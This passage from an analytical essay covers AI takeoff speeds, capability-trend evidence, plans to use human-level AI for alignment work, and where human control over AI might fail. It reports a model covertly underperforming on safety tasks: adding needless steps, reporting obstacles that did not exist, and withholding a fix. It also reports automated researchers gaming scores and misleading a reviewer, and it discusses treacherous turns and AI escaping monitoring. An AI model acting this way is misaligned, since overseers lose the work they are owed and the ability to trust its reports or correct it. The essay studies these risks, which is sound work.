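Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) explains that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was deliberately looking for discontinuous technologies. The 32% is therefore roughly an upper limit for technology in general, but it is still too high to treat a jump as nearly impossible.

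Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of ten or more years' progress. The first was the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the second was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew much of the field into deep learning. The researchers could compare AlexNet with only two years of earlier competition results.

Ten years is also a very high bar for a technology that improves this quickly. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every seven months. A new model that raised it from one hour to a thousand hours overnight would be about ten doublings ahead, or just under six years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump, but it would be a very large one for someone trying to keep control of the model. The study is good evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are uncommon, but much weaker evidence about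 the smaller jumps that could carry an AI past the control threshold.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten large, robust jumps one by one. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aircraft had been steadily gaining speed and range for sixteen years, but those gains only showed up in the transatlantic record, all at once, when aircraft could fly the 1,600 or so miles. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace suggests that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted it.

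Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph carried short messages far faster than a ship, but it transmitted so slowly that a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

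### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line in 2021, and then debated it with Christiano. He was willing to grant that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect on the world, or that it would necessarily come years earlier.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. A fairly small change in design gave our ancestors abilities that carried over from chipping stone axes to building nuclear reactors. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, getting from chimpanzee to human took about seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though the post calls this comparison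 very forced.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for a very long time. He expected AI companies, which want those abilities, to find such an improvement early. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that such improvements exist, and that wanting one doesn't guarantee finding it in small steps. The example therefore shows that a jump is possible, but gives little idea of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are searching for improvements and testing each new model on hundreds of tasks.

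Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure, because regulation can keep a useful AI out of the economy for years but a dangerous AI can act without approval. He seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. He thought output would most likely grow at about its usual rate until AI killed everyone.

An AI preparing what Bostrom called a treacherous turn would make output even more misleading. The Astral Codex Ten account describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could wipe out humanity. Its intelligence grows smoothly throughout, but outsiders see an uneventful year followed by a catastrophe.

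Yudkowsky's reply that smooth causes can have abrupt effects matters most for the control threshold. He returned to the nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in neutron multiplication decides whether the reaction dies out or grows, and applied the same reasoning to deception. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will not try anything, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI, which might come only hours later, can hide all of it and may act.

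Christiano wrote that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in what AI systems can do, but was not predicting that the risk would emerge gradually. Control can therefore be lost suddenly even if ability rises smoothly, just as the time it took to cross the Atlantic dropped suddenly while aircraft range grew steadily. Smooth progress does offer a chance to work out roughly where the threshold is, if someone knows which ability to watch and the AI is not hiding it.

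### What AI researchers expected

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers never expected a takeoff lasting days. In the early 2010s, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and within thirty. The overall median answers were 10% and 75%. Researchers at a conference on artificial general intelligence answered 15% and 90%, while the most-cited AI researchers answered 5% and 50%. The paper reporting these results, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), reached one of the main online archives only years later.

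*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports three later surveys that included a similar question, but about AI vastly better than humans.

| Survey | Median chance within 2 years of human level | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent gave a takeoff within two years only a one in ten chance, even though two years is far longer than the days or weeks in the classic scenario. That answer stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, while language models went from a minor research topic to a widely known product. So if safety writers came to expect a slower takeoff in those years, they were moving towards what the wider field already believed.

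The same respondents took an intelligence explosion quite seriously. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave about even odds that, once AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents may not have considered the two questions together, and they were not chosen for forecasting skill. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part. Small wording changes moved answers to other questions by decades, so the steady 10% could partly reflect a habit of giving round numbers to unfamiliar questions.

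For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

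### Longer tasks, and a benchmark that fell in eight months

Researchers can now check these beliefs against the record of language models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. The measure is useful because it puts models of very different ability on the same scale.

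*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and about 12 hours for the leading model of February 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

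The time horizon grew from 30 seconds to 27 hours in roughly four years, a factor of more than 3,000, or between eleven and twelve doublings. Models released in between had intermediate time horizons, such as about an hour in March 2025. Nothing in this record looks like a single jump from useless to overwhelming AI.

The individual figures are much less certain than the overall rise. The 12-hour estimate had an error range of 5 to 66 hours, which includes 27. The February and November figures alone would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, but they come from different sets of tasks. METR (2026) also disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times. This much uncertainty could easily hide a twofold or threefold jump between one model and the next.

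The pace has also increased. METR's original data showed a doubling roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. After one year at the faster pace, models are about eleven months ahead of the old trend, even if no single release stood out. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in some earlier technologies. The first high-temperature superconductor was only moderately ahead of its trend, but progress in the following years was more than ten times as fast as before.

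*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January data, had already reported the tenfold pace. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

These figures come from tasks that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as much cleaner than real, economically valuable labour. It also reports that AI scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend implies. At an 80% success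 rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. If that is right, the published trend exaggerates both the length of the tasks AI can handle and how fast that length is growing. The slower growth is still gradual, so it does not suggest a hidden jump.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, looks far more abrupt. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's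 models.

Steady improvement can produce a rise like this. Suppose a model's odds of success double every month, starting from 1%. Its score is about 4% after two months, 14% after four, 39% after six and 72% after eight. An observer would have reported almost no progress in May and a breakthrough in November. Results from two dates are not enough to tell whether the real path was this smooth, but they do show that a test score may give little warning. A company that planned to add safeguards once its models reached 10% would have had only a few months before they reached 70%.

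Another way to look for jumps is to check whether forecasters predicted the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is what one would expect if progress is continuous, although one year is a small sample.

Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on who has the data. METR studied internal information at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos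 with no other change in pace, but including the unreleased models shows a general acceleration. People outside a company may therefore see a sudden jump in what its staff saw as continuous progress, and the staff will have had months longer to prepare.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, where models still worked mainly as assistants to people. This fits Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

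### Beyond the human level

The record counts against some versions of the fast-takeoff story. In 2018 Christiano described his opponents as imagining a world much like 2018's, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage. In 2026 several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, and many people use them at work. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might go from below the dullest human to above Einstein in perhaps a month also fits the record poorly, at least for single skills. The time horizon took about twenty months to rise from one hour to 27 hours, and tasks of both lengths are well within the range of work that people do.

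He could defend his view with a distinction he drew in 2021 between the broad but shallow abilities that language models learn from huge amounts of data and the deeper generality that humans have. If that distinction is sound, today's models may be improving mainly in shallow abilities, and the sudden step could still be ahead. But this defence grows weaker with every difficult task that the supposedly shallow systems learn to do. It would be more convincing if he named a task that they should fail at until the step arrives.

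The evidence so far does little to settle the larger dispute over whether there will be an intelligence explosion. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, distinguishes such an explosion from a jump in ability around the human level. It lists Yudkowsky as expecting both, Hanson as expecting neither, and Christiano as expecting an explosion without a jump. Smooth progress up to human level is evidence against a jump on the way there, but Christiano and Hanson both predicted smooth progress, so it doesn't favor either of them. It also leaves open whether AI that does all its own research would improve at a steady rate or faster and faster.

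Progress can also be continuous and still leave little time. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would take more than three and a half years to grow from 27 hours to about 2,000, the number of hours a person works in a year. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would take less than two years.

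## The window in which AI is human-level and still controllable

A takeoff lasting years would give people time to use human-level AI, most obviously for unfinished safety research. I. J. Good had hoped to get such help from an ultraintelligent machine. In the 2020s, researchers began to consider using weaker machines that people could still restrain to help make later, stronger ones safe.

### From a hope to a plan

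Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described this idea in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims that people intended, and one of his hopes for achieving it was "limited AI". Developers might train an AI to write the code that a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves some goal. Imitation leaves less room for unexpected schemes. They could also build an AI that cares only about the next few hours, or one that understands alignment research but not human psychology. Such systems might be able to do huge amounts of research on making later, unlimited systems safe.

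Karnofsky noted that an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable, so this hope depends on developers choosing to put safety first. He also feared that things would get "too weird, too fast". Methods that keep a human-like AI honest could fail without anyone noticing on a much more capable one, which might only appear honest while it prepared to take over. He thought a race between developers was the most likely cause of such a rush, although he didn't rule out a sudden jump in the technology itself.

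OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the work of more complex models, and later to generate new alignment ideas.

OpenAI also wanted takeoff to start soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outsiders, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that many at OpenAI considered an early but slow takeoff the safest kind. If developers wait, more and better chips accumulate, and somebody could later use them all at once to make a sudden jump. Starting early puts the chips to use as they appear. The essay adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems.

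One reader of the essay guessed that pausing for six months now would mean losing about three months later, when AI is more capable. At that rate, hurrying makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another reader thought it was worth ten, which would strongly favor hurrying. Nobody has measured either number. A third reader objected that OpenAI could make AI arrive sooner but couldn't choose a slow takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a fast takeoff whatever companies do, hurrying only reduces the time available before it.

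In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* turned the idea into a project with a deadline. It announced a new team that aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI chose this plan because its existing methods relied on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Under the plan, people would only have to align an AI at about their own level, and AI would do most of the rest.

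To align that first automated researcher, the team planned to use AI to help people judge work they could not easily evaluate, and to search automatically for signs of bad behaviour in the model's internals and outputs. It would then deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI said it was aiming for superintelligence rather than AGI, a lower bar, because it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop.

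The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the real share at around 1–2%, on old hardware.

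OpenAI never gave the plan the resources it called for, so the team's end is poor evidence about whether a human-level AI could do alignment research. It is better evidence about whether a company under commercial pressure will use the window for safety work.

Work toward the goal continued at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Hendrik Kirchner was among the researchers who had left OpenAI. He and Leike co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, reached a score of 0.97. A score of 1.0 means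 that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith described the window more precisely in a 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety". He starts from two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up further capability research. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next AI safe, judge how dangerous it is, and hold back its development if they have to. If AI speeds up capability research while alignment research still moves at the pace of human labour, he expects people to soon have systems they can't control, unless they exercise great restraint.

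Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI could radically improve safety work, if people can get it to do that work, but couldn't feasibly disempower humanity. An AI in this range might want to take over, but given the countermeasures in place, no plan available to it would have more than a trivial chance of success.

The sweet spot overlaps with the human-level window but isn't identical to it. It opens when AI becomes very useful for safety work, which could happen before or after AI matches people across most cognitive jobs. The level of AI capability at which it closes depends partly on what people do to make a takeover harder. For example, they could use AI to help prove that important software has no exploitable flaws, or to watch computer networks for signs of rogue AI. With these defenses in place, a more capable AI would still be unable to disempower humanity.

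Carlsmith thinks a limited amount of restraint may achieve the most inside the sweet spot. To use invented numbers, if a thousand people work on AI safety and governments can enforce a pause of just one year, a pause before the sweet spot yields about a thousand researcher-years of work. Inside it, if AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, the same pause yields the equivalent of ten thousand. A later pause might yield even more, but the AI doing the work would be able to overthrow the people it works for.

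He does not claim that this settles when to pause. Pausing early may not use up the restraint needed later, because it would give governments and companies practice and could make a later pause easier. He also says that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race towards danger and stop at the last moment. Inside the sweet spot, AI could also speed up capability research a lot, so a developer would give up more progress with each month of holding back than it did before.

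Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people are relying on it to choose not to. He distinguishes between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motives. He expects that people will eventually have to rely on motives to some extent, because restricting a superintelligence's options would require superhuman oversight. The danger is lower if a takeover would need thousands of copies to coordinate on a single difficult plan than if one copy could manage it alone in many different ways.

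An AI can enter this zone without crossing the control threshold, because good motives may keep loss of control unlikely even if the AI could bring it about. But people then need evidence about its motives rather than its options. They can check its options by attacking their own safeguards to see whether they hold. Checking its motives is much harder, because good behaviour could precede what Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

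Carlsmith gives three ways in which the window could fail to help:

- There may be no sweet spot, because any AI capable enough to transform safety work can already disempower humanity.
- AI may pass through it too quickly. How long people have depends on how wide the sweet spot is, how fast AI is improving, and how much they can slow down.
- People may be unable to use the AI's labour. They might fail to tell good safety research from bad, or an AI seeking power might do safety work badly on purpose while doing capability work well.

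A fourth worry in the essay is that developers may spend too little on AI for safety, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team.

One reader objected that the essay sorts people's worries about AI rather than describing the AI itself. He also pointed out that each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can safely handle, so it is unclear whose window the essay refers to. One company might have its AI safely in the sweet spot while a rival with weaker countermeasures has lost control of an AI that is no more capable. Carlsmith replied that he knew about these complications and had chosen to keep the picture simple.

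### Could an AI that solves alignment also rebel?

Carlsmith discusses writers who reject the whole approach, including Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people would have to align AI before they could safely use it to solve alignment. Joe Rogero developed a related objection on LessWrong in October 2025, in response to Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had imagined handing safety research over to AIs that outdo the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields.

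Rogero thought that an AI this competent, running as fast and in as many copies as today's models, might already be able to take over the world. He then argued that it would not stay ignorant of its own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities. If the AI asked a person about every one, it would never get anything done, so it has to be good at reconciling competing aims by itself. Such an AI would probably also notice where its own aims differ from its developers' aims, especially if its job is to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want.

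A weaker AI might be safer, but Rogero doubted that it could make real progress on alignment. Even if some range of capability were high enough for the research and too low for a rebellion, it would be too narrow for developers to reach reliably with current tools. He expected the leading companies to go straight past it in pursuit of more capable AI.

Greenblatt accepted that people could not hand over all safety research to an AI that was too weak to rebel, since deferring to the AI on everything would put it in a position to take over. But he had been imagining an aligned AI, not a misaligned one held in check by restrictions. Aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly would be hard, he wrote, but aligning an AI only just capable enough to take on the research might be much easier. Weaker AI could help with that by adding a great deal of labour to the human effort.

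Both men place a full handover of safety research to AI in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where safety depends on what the AI wants. They disagree about whether people can align an AI well enough at that level without first nearly solving alignment for superintelligence.

For Greenblatt, "well enough" means that the AI isn't plotting against its developers and really tries to do what they want, even on open-ended work that is hard to check. He thought dedicated effort might achieve this, and that AIs might not plot anyway. Rogero thought that partial alignment adds almost no safety until the problem is very nearly solved. Developers can train an AI to be competent but don't know how to give it specific goals, and he held that this applies to weak AI as much as to strong AI. He thought that anyone who understood minds well enough to fully align even a weak AI would understand most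 of what they needed to align a superintelligence.

Rogero also said that the premise assumes misaligned goals, because people who could build a powerful AI without them would not need its help. That doesn't follow, because an engineer might know how to make a trustworthy AI slightly more capable than a top expert but have no idea how to make a trustworthy superintelligence, and that AI's help would then be very useful. This shows that Greenblatt's plan is coherent, but not that such an engineer exists.

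The plan also has to work repeatedly. Suppose each generation of AI aligns the next one 95% of the time, and it takes ten generations to get from the first automated researcher to superintelligence. If the failures are independent, the chance that every handover succeeds is only about 60%. A failure could also be hard to notice, because the people who might have caught it have handed the checking over to AI. But an AI that is trying to help may get better at aligning its successor as it becomes more capable, so the success rate could rise.

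The size of the window also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. A reader of the exchange compared it to an excavation that might be all sand or might soon hit bedrock. If alignment consists of thousands of ordinary problems, AI that works like a good engineer will solve them. If it needs a few breakthroughs of genius, an AI able to make them is more likely to be beyond human control, which makes the window smaller.

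Some researchers, including Greenblatt, also look for ways to get useful work out of AI that they do not trust.

### AI that fixes measurable faults

By 2026, researchers could test parts of this argument on real systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated alignment researcher to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong).

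Five copies worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the model's score on three to five safety tests, shared the result with the other copies, and tried again. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but made no progress on a third would score zero. They threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The AI could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and it never saw the test questions.

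Anthropic reports that the methods worked on all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra test hidden from the AI, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging two and a half years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The AI beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20%. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

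The contest was uneven because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI could try about 150 methods, some of which would have scored well by luck, and keep the best. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They showed that AI can search quickly and cheaply for a solution when solutions can be tested automatically.

They also tried something closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

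This is encouraging for Greenblatt's side, but less so than the two percentages suggest. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, only slightly below its student's 158. The early version had already had some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same audit scores that produced the 65%, so the result may partly reflect optimization for the audit. A chain of such steps might extend to much more capable models, but the experiment tested only one very small step.

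A monitor that read the automated researchers' reasoning flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the AI had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data to imitate a test, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports as a success. Chen and colleagues warn that these AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or choose which results to show.

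They also explain why safety research might fall behind as AI improves. Their tests take minutes, so the AI could try many ideas. But some faults may show up only after an AI has worked independently for days, and each trial would then take far longer. If capability research still gets quick feedback, it could speed up more than alignment research does, and the window could close before the alignment work is done.

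### AI that judges research

Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no automatic test. For example, nobody can score a forecast of how a future AI will behave until that AI exists. To take over this kind of research, AI has to judge for itself first which projects deserve attention and then whether the work is good.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of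 the time.

Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's lead over chance is barely detectable. Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

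Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on judgement, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. This is roughly the pattern Carlsmith worried about, in which the skills for capability research arrive well before some of the skills for safety research.

The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed their scores. Discussion and the removal of less confident answers raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it to 77%. If experts barely agree on which proposals are good, they will also struggle to tell whether an AI has good judgement. A low score on TASTE might mean that the model is wrong or, occasionally, that the experts missed something, and nobody can reliably tell which.

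### AI that quietly does less

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a more direct problem with using AI for safety research. Its staff had noticed in August that the GPT-6 Astra model was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety projects, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that one researcher using Astra to study sabotage by AI made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

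To test whether the subject of the work was responsible, OpenAI built pairs of technically identical coding tasks. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden rubric when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

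OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see which ones accounted for the gap:

| Attempts removed from the comparison | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the model's reasoning stated an intention to hide that it was helping less | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Open refusals and stated intentions to hide something explain little of the gap. Excluding the attempts in which Astra had some ethical doubt removes almost all of it. This association doesn't prove that doubt caused the gap, but telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. Some of the tasks could make anyone uneasy. In one, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, and Astra held back a fix for their code without telling them.

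In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who thought the simplest explanation for the underperformance was that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that a surprise like this shows that developers do not understand what is going on inside their models, and that they should back off from letting AI improve itself.

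Carlsmith imagined an AI sabotaging safety work because it wanted power. Astra shows that developers can lose much of an AI's labour even when the AI has no such motive. Safety researchers often have to build deceptive models or look for ways around safeguards, so a model trained to avoid harm may be reluctant to help with the very work the window is meant for. OpenAI's monitors also missed most of these cases. A researcher who trusted Astra's reports could have concluded that a promising method did not work.

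The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training continued. OpenAI has not found the exact cause, but developers may well be able to correct a problem that appears during ordinary training. If the model had openly refused, the researchers would at least have known to use another one.

### Why control holds for now

These studies are about whether AI can help. Carlsmith's definition also requires that AI have no option of disempowering humanity, and the best recent evidence on that comes from METR. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

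METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

If METR is right, people were still in control in July 2026 largely because AI was not yet capable enough to escape their control. Better safeguards would widen the window, and better evidence about AI's motives would make it less dangerous to leave. Limited capability does neither, and developers are spending heavily to make AI more capable, which removes this protection. Some of the abilities that would make an AI a better safety researcher, such as working alone for weeks or finding flaws in a monitoring system, would also make it harder to contain.

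## Competing answers to where control fails

METR concluded that people are still in control mainly because AI is not yet capable enough to escape. If so, people need to know at what level of capability control would fail. Some writers place this threshold at superintelligence, some at human level or lower, and some at the start of automated AI research. Others doubt that any particular level of capability marks the threshold. They disagree because they expect control to fail for different reasons, only some of which depend on a fast takeoff.

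### One AI that outmatches everyone

Bostrom expected control to fail once a superintelligence had a decisive strategic advantage, which a fast takeoff makes much more likely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep the threshold at superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but no longer rely on speed. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, they write that AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They consider a very fast takeoff fairly likely, but expect everyone to die even without one.

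Yudkowsky and Soares also think nobody can tell how close the danger is. They return to Yudkowsky's example of chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ mainly in size. AI might cross a similar threshold when developers make a model a few times larger, or it might first need a new design and ten years of research. They see this uncertainty as a reason to act early, because there may be very little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

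The claim that speed doesn't change the outcome assumes that people couldn't use the extra time to make AI safe. If takeoff lasted twenty years and each generation of AI helped to align the next, as Greenblatt hopes, speed could decide whether people survive. The book's answer is that people can practise only on AI too weak to kill them, and their methods then have to work on the first attempt with AI strong enough to do so. That makes continuity more important than speed, since those methods have a better chance of working if the step from the last harmless AI to the first deadly one is small.

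Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, questions whether intelligence alone would bring an AI so much power. An AI that needs new technology to overpower people has to test its ideas, and an experiment takes as long for a genius as for anyone else. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this as a search through a pool of ideas, of which a fraction *r* would work. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the AI picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks one at random. The chance that a test succeeds is:

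β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose one idea in ten would work. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests, and a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91%, so it makes progress 4.8 times as fast. Even if almost none of the ideas would work, the superintelligence can't be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of the two βs. Slow experiments hold back both the researcher and the superintelligence. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect searcher finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting but needed 902 in a physical one where each test took a hundred times as long. Making the AI wait for permission at some steps reduced its advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

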